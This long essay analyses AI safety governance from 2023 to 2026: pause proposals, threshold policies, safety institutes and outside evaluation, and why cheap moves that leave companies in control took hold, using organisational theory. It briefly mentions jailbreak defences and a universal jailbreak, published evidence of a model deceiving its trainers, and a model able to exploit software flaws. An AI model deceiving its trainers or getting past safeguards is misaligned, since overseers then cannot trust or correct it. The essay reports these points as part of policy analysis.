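In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he announced that Anthropic would delay its next major training run by at least six weeks, and said he wanted a law. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), his proposal would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the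 training or deployment of a model that did not meet safety standards suited to its abilities. Federal law would be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait, between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei would require by law. A short wait may be all that a company will risk alone. Anthropic had also listed its shares on 19 November in the largest public offering ever (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026), so it now answers to outside shareholders. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the training delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

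The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wanted Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Without an answer, readers can't tell how much Amodei objects to pausing at all and how much to pausing unilaterally. thezvi also thought evaluators were not getting the full employee-like access the companies had promised. He agreed with Amodei that complying with an AI law should not shield companies from lawsuits.

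| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2025 | What came back in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | Rejected | Separate delays at Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly much shorter than six months |
| Licensing | Rejected | Amodei's proposal that regulators be able to block training and deployment |
| Limits on computing power | Adopted in weaker form, as reporting rules and extra duties | Discussion of limits as one way to pace development |
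| Coordinated pausing | Ignored | Calls by Amodei, Altman and Brockman for shared standards |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed, then adopted in weaker form as SB 53 | Outside audits, voluntary under the White House accord |

Most of the revived ideas were still proposals in early December, and people disagreed about what they were proposing. ChinaTalk observed that nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like. It said American regulation seemed to be heading toward longer safety testing before public release. That would delay products without slowing the growth of the models' abilities inside the companies.

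### Did direct or conditional regulation have more support?

In February 2026, Habryka and Karnofsky argued over which kind of regulation politicians wanted. Habryka thought politicians had shown more appetite for measures that immediately raise the cost of AI development, such as liability, taxes on chips or a moratorium on new data centers. He cited SB 1047 and the data-center moratorium favored by Senator Bernie Sanders and others, but admitted that many of the moratorium's supporters had environmental motives. Karnofsky saw almost no momentum for slowing AI directly and more for testing models and requiring safeguards to match, citing SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.

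Habryka and Karnofsky were partly counting different things, since Habryka relied heavily on what legislators had proposed and said, and Karnofsky on what had passed. Karnofsky also thought it unfair to compare a whole family of direct measures with one narrow kind of conditional rule.

Karnofsky has the better case on the laws that passed. No government adopted the pause, licensing or the cap, and SB 1047 was vetoed. But SB 53 and the EU Code do not require a company to stop at any threshold, so they are not the if-then commitments he had helped to promote. Habryka noted that the EU's AI Act imposes duties as soon as it takes effect. SB 53 does too, but both laws are much milder than anything Habryka wanted.

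Coordinated pausing, the purely conditional proposal, did worse than SB 1047, which passed both houses of California's legislature. Habryka claimed that SB 1047 did not depend on evaluations. This isn't quite right, because the bill required developers to test their models and forbade the release of any that were too dangerous. Since the bill mixed conditional and unconditional measures, its fate can't settle the argument for either side.

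Events after February slightly support both Habryka and Karnofsky. Habryka can point out that more than a thousand employees, and then the heads of rival companies, spoke openly of slowing down. By one campaigner's count, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AI that matches humans or escapes their control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. Karnofsky can point to the form of the new proposals, since Altman and Brockman want safeguards at each capability threshold, and Amodei's waiting period would apply only after a large jump in ability.

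OpenAI paused because of accidents, and Anthropic paused because its chief executive judged that its safeguards were not ready. Neither man's kind of regulation caused these pauses.

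## What separates the moves that took hold from those that did not?

Companies ignored the 2023 call for a six-month pause, yet within two years many of them had published safety policies and let outsiders test their models. Governments opened institutes to study AI developers' systems but did not license the developers. The table scores eleven moves on the three tests for taking hold. They are the four practices, the five failed proposals, and two moves that companies adopted and then gave up (Superalignment's share of OpenAI's computing power and the promise to pause).

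| Move | Spread | Persistence | Changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | Yes, though thinly at Meta and hardly at all at xAI | The work has lasted; particular teams often have not | Partly; they have rarely held back a model |
| Outside evaluation | Yes, to several evaluators | Yes, since 2022 | Partly; companies open their systems but decide on releases alone |
| Capability-threshold policies | Yes, to about a dozen companies | Yes, with weaker promises | Yes at Anthropic, partly at OpenAI, little evidence elsewhere |
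| AI safety institutes | Yes, to about ten governments | Well in Britain, unevenly elsewhere | Partly; companies now submit unreleased models |
| Promise to pause alone if safeguards fall behind | Yes, to four leading companies | No | Partly; it pushed Anthropic to build safeguards |
| Superalignment's fifth of OpenAI's computing power | No | No, under a year | Little |
| Six-month pause | No | Never began | No |
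| Licensing | No | Never began | No |
| Cap on training compute | No; governments used thresholds for reporting instead | Never began | No |
| Coordinated pausing | No | Never began | No |
| SB 1047 | No; the governor vetoed it | Never began | No, though SB 53 kept parts of it |

The scores get worse from left to right. None of the four practices changed conduct everywhere it spread, though all four would look like clear successes if we counted only adopters.

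### Form or substance?

Sociologists have a standard explanation for this pattern. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why schools, hospitals and government offices have elaborate official procedures that often have little to do with their daily work. Because such organizations can't easily prove that their work succeeds, people judge them by whether they have the departments, credentials and programs expected of a school or hospital. Organizations that have these get money and trust more easily.

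But general rules often fit particular cases badly, and sometimes contradict one another. A manager who enforced them all strictly would mostly create a public record of failure. Organizations solve this by decoupling, which means they keep the official structure, let staff do the work as they see fit, and make inspection ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore information on cure rates. They expected organizations in the same industry to have similar official structures but differ in practice. They also expected outsiders such as boards and accrediting agencies to accept the official version, because close inspection would damage everyone's confidence.

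AI companies fit the theory's starting conditions, since nobody can yet measure how safe a model is. Their threshold policies also look alike on paper. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed what twelve of these policies commit companies to do, using 65 weighted criteria. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, gave no company more than 35 percent. It calculated that a company combining the industry's best practices would still reach only 59 percent.

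Those ratings mainly measure documents. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, also asks a panel of experts to grade what companies do. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the panel found a "persistent gap" between published frameworks and actual safety practices. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies. Anthropic got a B- for its safety framework, Meta a C- and xAI a D, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. It found that xAI had thresholds but no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision, and it found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

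The institute wants stricter rules, and its panel included Stuart Russell, who signed the pause letter, and the president of Encode, which sponsored SB 1047. Its grades may well be harsh. But xAI's lack of a visible team fits the other evidence about the company, which is close to a pure case of decoupling.

Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks are the best evidence that a threshold policy can change what a company does. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky credits the policy for these defenses and describes work that no company would need to do just to look careful. Anthropic had to decide on customers' requests for exemptions from its filters, and get the partners that offer its models on other platforms to run the same filters. Its Responsible Scaling Officer tracked decisions in many departments that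 could weaken the defenses. Anthropic also published a report on its safeguards. When someone later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

How much protection the defenses provide is a separate question. A commenter on Karnofsky's account noted that UK AISI had needed many months to develop a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any question. A jailbreak for a single question takes much less effort. Another commenter replied that an attacker who has to try many prompts is easier to catch.

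Meyer and Rowan's theory allows for such changes in conduct, because they thought people who publicly commit to an official structure often also work behind the scenes to make it succeed. They called the resulting good faith "in no way fraudulent" and took no position on whether decoupled organizations do more good than harm.

Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, the most demanding part of the same policy, although GovAI observed that the company kept every protection it had already put in place. Karnofsky concludes that a public goal motivates a company only if the goal is both ambitious and achievable. He compares this to a five-kilometer race, which he runs faster when he aims for a personal record than for the world record.

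The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of the companies cited competitors. Some of these changes may have come before Anthropic's revision, so it may not explain all of them.

### The charge of safety-washing

Critics call all this safety-washing. On their account, AI safety now has enough standing that companies and governments feel they must pay lip service to it, but not enough to make them do more. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassured the public in ways that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. The institute also noted that the calls for restraint from AI companies in the first half of 2026 all depended on several well-resourced rivals, in the United States and China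 among other countries, stopping at the same time. No company offered to go first. (Anthropic did delay a training run on its own that November, though only by about six weeks.)

Safety-washing implies that someone means to mislead, whereas decoupling can happen among people who believe in what they are doing. Both probably occur. Karnofsky expects a threshold policy to have little or no effect at a company that adopted it only to look good, and to be dropped when it becomes inconvenient.

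The usual reply is that weak practices can become law, after which a company can't simply drop them. This has partly happened with threshold policies. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains that SB 53 and the RAISE Act now require the largest developers to follow their frameworks as well as publish them. A company that signed in Seoul purely for publicity may now be breaking the law if it ignores its own framework.

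This reply is partly right. But these laws mostly hold a company to its own written commitments, so a prudent lawyer will advise it to promise less. They raise the standard for developers that had no policy, but they also give developers with strict policies a reason to loosen them. The laws entrench whatever practices companies were willing to put in writing at the time.

### What companies already did

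Six explanations for why some moves took hold are worth testing against the table. The first comes from the history of SB 53, which required roughly what large developers were already doing.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, strongly supports this idea. It compares six state bills with the EU Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's legislative proposal. All nine include four duties: to have a safety framework, to publish it, to assess a model's risks and to reduce them. Leading developers were already doing all four. The state bills closest to industry practice became law, while the most demanding failed. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes SB 1047's "kill switch", the duty to be able to shut a model down.

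Outside evaluation is harder to explain. Anthropic and OpenAI had been letting evaluators test their models since about 2022, so legislators could have treated it as existing practice. New York's legislators put mandatory outside evaluation in the first version of the RAISE Act but removed it after fierce opposition. California's added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Both laws require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Companies had chosen to let evaluators in, and a legal duty would have taken away that choice. Illinois has since approved a bill that does require outside evaluation.

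Existing practice also can't explain why companies took up a practice in the first place. And companies help decide which practices become law. Anthropic published its proposal while legislators were debating the main state bills, and intended it to inform the debate. Laws may resemble company practice partly because companies support laws that match what they already do.

### Templates and staff

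Having a template to copy clearly helped threshold policies spread, and GovAI says many companies modeled theirs on Anthropic's. The policies reached twelve companies in a little over two years, whereas safety teams took about a decade to reach a handful. Governments also copied the institute's name, sometimes without copying much else about it.

A template helps a practice spread faster if companies are already willing to adopt it, but it mostly spreads the wording. Safety teams spread without a template, and some good templates went unused, including Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing. SB 1047 was a finished bill, but no other legislature passed one like it.

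Staff who move between organizations bring more substantial changes. In the table, the organizations that score highest for changed conduct are ones where people from the field went to work: Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and the British institute. xAI had a safety adviser and a published policy but few such staff, and the panel found little action to back up the policy. Karnofsky also thinks threshold policies get most of their effect from employees who take them seriously.

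It is hard to separate the effect of staff from that of the leaders who hired them, since Anthropic's founders would have cared about safety whoever joined later. Staff also have limited power. Leike took his research from OpenAI to Anthropic, but he did not take the fifth of its computing power that OpenAI had promised his team. In July 2026, 1,300 employees signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI development, but by December no company had accepted a binding limit on its pace. Shared staff also don't explain the Japanese or Singaporean institutes.

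### Support from opposed camps

Some moves appealed to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Karnofsky backed threshold policies in 2023 partly for this reason. Someone who thought disaster was likely could support a promise to stop at a dangerous threshold, and so could someone who thought no model would reach it soon. Safety institutes appealed to officials worried about extinction and those worried about hackers. METR's chart appealed to both safety researchers and investors. But the six-month pause appealed mainly to people already alarmed.

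Agreement in principle was not enough for coordinated pausing, though, since no group of developers adopted it despite strong support among experts.

Broad support can also depend on ambiguity. Many of Anthropic's employees and critics understood its policy as a binding promise, while Karnofsky saw it as a first draft that the company would revise. People with either view could support the policy until the higher thresholds came close enough to matter. Then Anthropic had to choose one reading, and the people who had relied on the other felt betrayed. The vague wording helped the policy spread but did not help preserve the promise to pause.

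### Ready for the right moment

The American political scientist John Kingdon proposed in 1984 that governments act when three usually separate things come together: people see something as a problem, experts have a workable proposal, and the political mood is favorable. He called the short periods when this happens "policy windows". They may open after a crisis or an election. People he called policy entrepreneurs, who spend time and money promoting an idea, try to use these windows, but most close before anyone can. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that experts may have to prepare solutions before politicians start paying attention, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone has time to work one out.

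Such a window opened in 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had impressed the public, and well-known scientists were warning of catastrophe. Karnofsky recalls that threshold policies appeared when the prospects for strong regulation were roughly at their peak. The policies and ARC Evals' tests were ready, and the British government had a newly funded taskforce that Sunak could redirect. Safety teams fit this explanation less well, because they formed years before politicians took an interest.

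The ideas that failed were ready too, since the pause letter and the proposals for licensing and a limit on computing power all appeared that same spring. Readiness can't explain why only some ideas took hold.

Work since Kingdon helps a little. Signé's *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026) distinguishes getting an idea onto the agenda from getting it adopted. It describes a model with one window for producing a proposal and another for turning it into policy, and vetoes and party politics matter much more in the second. SB 1047 got through the first window but not the second. Signé also reports that a proposal's chances depend on whether it is technically feasible, fits prevailing values and has an acceptable cost. Cost is also an explanation in its own right.

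A dramatic event may also fail to open a window. Signé cites research finding that the effect depends on how clear the event's causes and harms are, and on whether organized groups are ready to act. One campaigner recalls that some people in AI safety expected development to stop at the first evidence of a model deceiving its trainers. Anthropic then published such evidence, and within days experts were debating whether it counted.

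Events in 2026 offer a better test, because by then the field had organized groups and years of written proposals. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find and exploit thousands of unknown software flaws. CSIS reports that the White House then considered having the government review the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June created only a voluntary arrangement. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give the American institute, CAISI, early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done in 2024. The White House accord that followed the Hugging Face attack asked for little beyond what Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing. In both cases, politicians chose an existing practice and made it a little more common.

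The one exception came on 12 June, when the US government used its export-control powers to bar anyone who was not a US citizen from using Mythos or its publicly released successor, Fable. The order came within days of Fable's release and was expensive for Anthropic. The government already had the legal power, so it didn't need a new law or anyone's consent. But the order restricted who could use the models and set no rules for training or testing them.

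Signé notes a long-standing complaint that Kingdon's framework is too flexible to test. The problem is worse in AI, where alarming events have come so often that almost any adoption can be matched to one.

### Cost, and who decides

The four practices required little of the organizations that adopted them. Safety staff were a small share of the workforce at the companies Glass.ai counted. An evaluator needs access and some employees' time. A policy can take months to write, but most companies started from someone else's. Even Britain's institute, the best funded, cost little by government standards.

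The moves that failed generally required more sacrifice. The promise to pause is the clearest example, because Anthropic kept it while that required little sacrifice and gave it up once it looked likely to require much more.

Coordinated pausing doesn't fit this pattern. Like a threshold policy, it would have imposed no burden on a company until a model failed its tests, yet nobody adopted it. The main difference is who decides. A company with its own policy judges its own models and can rewrite the rules, whereas under coordinated pausing a failed test at a rival could stop its work. Most of the other moves that failed would also have given outsiders power over a company's decisions. Regulators would have decided whether to license a model or how much computing power a developer could use, and SB 1047 would have let a state sue a developer over its decision to release a model. The four practices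 that took hold all leave the final decision with the company. It can overrule its safety team, ignore an evaluator or revise its policy, and the safety institutes have no power to stop it.

Of the eleven moves, those that took hold generally required few resources and little loss of control over what to train and release. Superalignment is the only failure that involved no loss of control, and it required a great deal of computing power.

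Being easy to adopt is clearly not enough for a safety measure to take hold. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, has spoken of about 40 measures, none of which seem especially hard, that would remove much of the risk from near-term models. He has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to adopt. Companies also sometimes make large sacrifices, as OpenAI did when it paused after its accidents, but on terms they set themselves.

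### How far eleven cases can go

The cases are not independent. Threshold policies relied on evaluators' tests, the institutes hired from the same circle, the promise to pause was part of those policies, and SB 53 grew out of SB 1047. An explanation that fits these cases well therefore has much less support than it would if they were unrelated.

Suppose that a feature has no influence at all, and has an even chance of matching the outcome in each case. It would match eleven independent cases about once in 2,000 tries. But if the eleven are linked so closely that they amount to only four, it would match them all once in 16. With six such features to try, the chance that at least one of them matches everything by luck is

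1 − (15/16)⁶ ≈ 32%

The choice of cases especially favors cost as an explanation. The failures in the table are famous because they were ambitious, and ambitious proposals are usually expensive. Cheap proposals that nobody took up leave little trace, and Shlegeris's list suggests there are many of them. A table that included them would probably show several cheap moves that failed.

Most of the moves also date from 2023 or later, so "persistence" here means lasting three or four years at most. Much of the evidence about conduct comes from insiders such as Karnofsky, because outsiders rarely see what a company would have done otherwise. Adding control to the definition of cost after seeing that coordinated pausing didn't fit is also a well-known way to protect a theory from contrary evidence.

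Low cost is still the best explanation. Moves have usually needed it to take hold, but it has not guaranteed that they would. Shared staff is the second-best explanation, and it probably explains more about how deeply a practice took root than about how far it spread. Templates and policy windows mostly affected the timing.

New events could count against the cost explanation. One would be a leading developer letting an outside body stop its training or releases, and obeying for a year or more while a serious rival keeps going. Another would be Congress passing something like Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period when no company has yet voluntarily waited that long, which would also count against the idea that law follows practice. Anthropic's delayed training run, due to start in January 2027, is a smaller test. A six-week delay is short enough to fit the explanation, but a delay of many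 months while OpenAI and Google kept training would not fit.

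## Does the pattern argue against planning?

If nobody planned the field as a whole, and the moves that took hold were mostly the cheap ones, detailed planning can look like wasted effort. The argument against it runs as follows:

1. The field's main practices arose without a master plan.
2. Practices that arise this way fit their circumstances better than planned ones do.
3. So the field should put its effort into experiments rather than plans.

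The first step is true of the field as a whole but not of every practice, since METR planned threshold policies carefully. Someone can therefore accept it and still think that each practice needed more planning than it got.

The usual reason for thinking that unplanned practices fit better is that people try things, drop what fails and copy what works, so whatever survives has passed a test that a plan on paper has not. But it matters what the test was. Honda's executives found out whether Americans would buy a small motorcycle by selling some, whereas AI companies that kept a safety practice found out mainly that they could tolerate it. That is weak evidence that the practice would prevent a catastrophe, and nobody can safely test that by trial and error. OpenAI learned from the attack on Hugging Face and tightened its controls, but the field exists largely to prevent accidents too severe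 to learn from.

Emergent patterns can also be bad. In one example from Mintzberg's research on American policy in Vietnam, President Kennedy sent thousands of advisers to help South Vietnam's army, and many of them gradually joined the fighting before any president had openly decided on an American war. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic each began partly as a more trustworthy alternative to an existing company, but together they helped produce a race between AI companies that Altman and Amodei now say they want to slow.

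Suppose, though, that unplanned practices really did fit better. To recommend experiments over plans, we would still need to know how often each succeeds, and the history of the successes can't tell us that. Imagine that people in a field launch 90 improvised projects and 10 carefully planned ones, and that three of the improvised projects and one of the planned ones take hold. Three quarters of the successes were improvised. But the success rates were

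improvised: 3/90 ≈ 3%

planned: 1/10 = 10%

so planning worked three times as often. In AI safety we can't calculate either rate, because few people recorded the small projects that went nowhere.

Experiments also need planning. Somebody has to decide beforehand what to try, what would count as failure and when to stop, or the organization will learn little from the result.

### Learning 1, Planning 0

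Management scholars had nearly the same argument about companies. In *The design school*, Mintzberg (1990) attacked a model he thought lay behind almost all advice on strategy. In this model, the chief executive consciously works out a simple, explicit strategy that matches the organization's strengths to external threats and opportunities, and other people then carry it out.

Mintzberg objected that this separates thinking from acting, and that organizations often can't know their strengths until they have tried to use them. The managers of a supermarket chain he had studied expected discount stores to suit the company, since customers in both push carts past shelves to a checkout. The discount stores did poorly, partly because their goods went out of style and attracted thieves more than groceries did. Fast-food restaurants seemed less like supermarkets but did well. He doubted that anyone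 could have learned this without trying it.

Igor Ansoff had helped make corporate planning respectable with a 1965 book based on his years at Lockheed. In *Critique of Henry Mintzberg's ‘The design school’*, Ansoff (1991) replied that Mintzberg's method was unsound and that his claims conflicted with what companies were observed to do. He accepted that trial and error works when change comes in small steps and more slowly than an organization can respond. When change is faster, he thought, managers who think ahead save time and can rule out hopeless moves without trying them. He had some evidence, including an earlier study of acquisitions by American manufacturers, which he had helped run and which found that companies that planned generally did better.

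Mintzberg's rejoinder, "Learning 1, Planning 0", relied heavily on Pascale's interviews with the Honda executives. In Puyt and Antoniou (2026), published in *Perspectives in Strategy*, Mintzberg recalls the conference where Pascale first presented the interviews. The next morning, he says, the Harvard strategist Michael Porter, who had missed the talk, praised the older account of Honda's brilliance, and people in the audience snickered. Mintzberg also told Puyt and Antoniou that his view rested on about 15 studies of how strategies had actually developed.

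Those studies are good evidence that strategies often form without plans, but they were not designed to compare the results of companies that planned and companies that didn't. One study was of Air Canada, whose strategy he described as "very planned", though not visionary. Honda is a single company, and people study it because it succeeded. Ansoff's evidence has a different weakness, since managers who plan their acquisitions may also be better managers in other ways.

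The economist John Kay thought the Honda dispute could not be settled and didn't need to be. *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success* (Kay, 2004) retells the executives' story that Mr. Honda was especially confident in the larger motorcycles because their handlebars resembled the eyebrows of Buddha. That was a poor basis for a plan, and the plan failed. But whether planning or luck produced the eventual success, Kay drew the lesson that the company had a distinctive ability, used it to build innovative products and found the right way to distribute them.

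Mintzberg's position was milder than his title suggests. In 1987, three years before the quarrel, he wrote that strategy walks on two feet, one deliberate and one emergent. He quotes the passage in *Mike—you should have been here yesterday*, including the warning that "purely emergent strategy-making precludes control". Puyt and Antoniou also conclude that most organizations need both deliberate and emergent strategy, and that nobody settled the debate.

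For AI safety, the important disagreement is over speed. Ansoff's reasoning supports planning, because AI models improve faster than governments and most charities can respond. Mintzberg would reply that fast, unpredictable change makes plans obsolete. The field's history partly supports both views. Anthropic rewrote its threshold policy partly because its tests had proved inconclusive, but ARC Evals had something to offer politicians in 2023 only because it had started work before they took an interest. This suggests preparing people and methods well in advance while expecting to rewrite the rules for using them.

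### Weeds and hothouses

Mintzberg also described what leaders should do. *Strategy Formation in an Adhocracy*, his 1985 study with McHugh of Canada's National Film Board, ends with a "grass roots" model of strategy formation. Mintzberg and McHugh categorized all 2,839 original films the Board completed between 1939 and 1975, looked for consistent patterns, and interviewed people who had been there about why the patterns changed. Ideas for films generally came from the film-makers. A committee that included their elected representatives chose among the ideas, and the Board's head almost always approved its choices.

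Mintzberg (2016), in *Need a strategy?*, restates the model by comparing strategies to plants. The usual advice is for the chief executive to plant and tend them on schedule, like tomatoes in a hothouse. Mintzberg thinks that in practice they first grow like weeds, wherever people have the resources and the capacity to learn. For example, an engineer meets a customer, gets an idea for a product and builds it without asking anyone. Other engineers copy her, the salespeople join in, and the company has a new strategy that may surprise its managers. The managers should stop it if it is destructive. If it is promising, they can pretend not to notice for a while and later pursue it deliberately.

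The pattern leaves plenty of planning to do, but that planning comes after someone has seen an approach work. Three companies already had threshold policies when ministers at the Seoul summit got a total of sixteen to promise them. British officials likewise made their taskforce permanent after running it for a few months.

The direct evidence for the model is one film company with about 950 permanent staff. Each film was a separate project, and a bad one did limited harm, so the Board could tolerate many unplanned initiatives. *From Autonomous Strategic Behaviour to Emergent Strategy* (Mirabeau, 2009) found that employees' own initiatives were an important precursor of emergent strategy in large, complex organizations too. But those organizations also had managers who could stop harmful initiatives, and a field has none. When Anthropic and other companies weakened their promises to pause,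 people who thought this destructive could criticize them, lobby for laws or resign, but none of them could overrule the companies.

Deciding which emergent strategies to encourage also requires a goal. Two people may agree that threshold policies have spread but disagree about whether to encourage them, because one wants AI development to proceed carefully and the other wants it to stop.

### The case for a plan

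Some people in AI governance therefore argue that the field needs a "theory of victory", a term from military strategy. They mean a description of a world in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI has become negligible, together with a plausible way to get there. Merely reducing the risk isn't enough for them, because even a small yearly risk accumulates. If the chance of such a catastrophe stayed at 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be

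1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

They also expect a clear goal to make the work easier, just as a beginner at chess may do better by learning one reliable opening than by memorizing every trap. People who never state their goals can undermine each other. For example, one charity might promote freely downloadable models so that defenders everywhere can use them, while another works to keep the most powerful models in a few hands.

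They have three main candidates. One is a lasting international ban on developing AI beyond a certain point, but this would need tight control over computing power in every relevant country. Another is a single, well-controlled AI system or agency with the power to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, but this could make its builders' mistakes permanent. The third is defensive acceleration, in which governments and companies develop protective technologies faster than harmful ones, but it is often unclear in advance whether a technology will help attackers or defenders.

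People who want the field to have a theory of victory haven't agreed on one. They advise undecided people to favor measures that would help under several theories, such as informing the public and strengthening AI governance organizations. This advice is sensible, but a field without a plan does roughly the same thing.

The course provider BlueDot published a more practical attempt by a writer who had spent over 100 hours on AI safety strategy. The writer calls for better coordination across the field, thinks this requires a good plan, and describes 11 ways to make one. The writer first tried listing the risks, breaking each into scenarios and steps, and looking for ways to block every step. About five major risks led to some 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of measures, many of which conflicted. The results often amounted to "muddle through doing generally good things".

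Working backward from success went better. The writer divided the path into five milestones, from making advanced AI controllable to sharing its benefits, so that different groups could each take responsibility for one. The milestones overlapped, since people might use AI to seize power at almost any stage. But the writer found some directions that helped with several of them, including buying time and learning from smaller mistakes before a catastrophic one. The writer tells planners to expect their first attempt to be wrong and advises that "an implemented mediocre plan usually beats a perfect plan gathering dust". Mintzberg would have had little objection to this use of planning as a way of learning.

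The best reason for a plan seems to be that separate organizations can only experiment with what one organization can do alone, and neither case for a plan gives this enough weight. An evaluator can try a new test and drop it if it fails, but no company can try a coordinated pause by itself. However many experiments the field runs, it will rarely discover measures, such as slowing AI development, that work only if several companies or countries act together. Somebody has to design these in advance and persuade the others.

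There is also a good case against using a single plan for everything. If most of the field's people and money follow one plan, a flaw in that plan makes all their work fail together. Habryka's complaint about the conditional plan was partly about this risk. A common plan seems worthwhile for the few measures that need joint action, such as shared standards and a way to check that rivals are following them, but variety is useful for the rest.

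Ferraro, Etzion and Gehman (2015), in *Tackling Grand Challenges Pragmatically*, recommend a similar mixture for problems such as climate change and poverty. Drawing on earlier studies of organizations, they propose lasting structures in which very different people can work together, statements and activities that each group can interpret in its own way, and many small experiments in different places. Somebody has to design the structures, and leaving room for interpretation can lead to disputes, as it did with Anthropic's promise to pause.

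### What an umbrella strategy would involve

Funders, evaluators and governments can each plan a few things firmly and leave the rest open. Mintzberg and Waters called this an umbrella strategy. Such a strategy still has to exclude something, and METR's aim of preventing surprise excluded very little. BlueDot's essay similarly calls vague plans "criticism-proof but also useless". Each invented case below includes a decision that tests where the strategy's boundary lies.

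A funder might decide that for three years its AI grants will help outsiders check companies' safety claims, using whatever methods applicants propose. One grantee, funded to look for deception in models, starts drafting audit rules for state legislators instead. The funder should let the work continue rather than hold the grantee to its proposal, because the rules serve the same aim, and ask at renewal whether any legislator has used them. It should end the grant if the staff have moved on to helping a company train better models.

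An evaluator might commit to telling the public what dangerous things new models can do, and let its researchers choose the tests. This leaves room for surprises like METR's chart. If a leading developer then offers three weeks inside its systems, with better access than any outsider has had, but demands a veto over publication, the evaluator should refuse, even if a competitor is likely to accept. It could reasonably agree to withhold the details of a security flaw until the developer has fixed it, because a delay doesn't let the developer suppress the finding.

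The British government could legally require every leading developer to give UK AISI access to each new model a fixed number of days before release, and let the institute choose its tests and change them as models improve. The law could instead list the tests that developers must run, but the list would soon be out of date. Access belongs in the law because a company that grants it voluntarily can also withdraw it, and because a legal duty would bind its competitors too. Ministers would also have to decide who can delay a release when the results are bad, a power UK AISI has not acquired in three years of voluntary testing.
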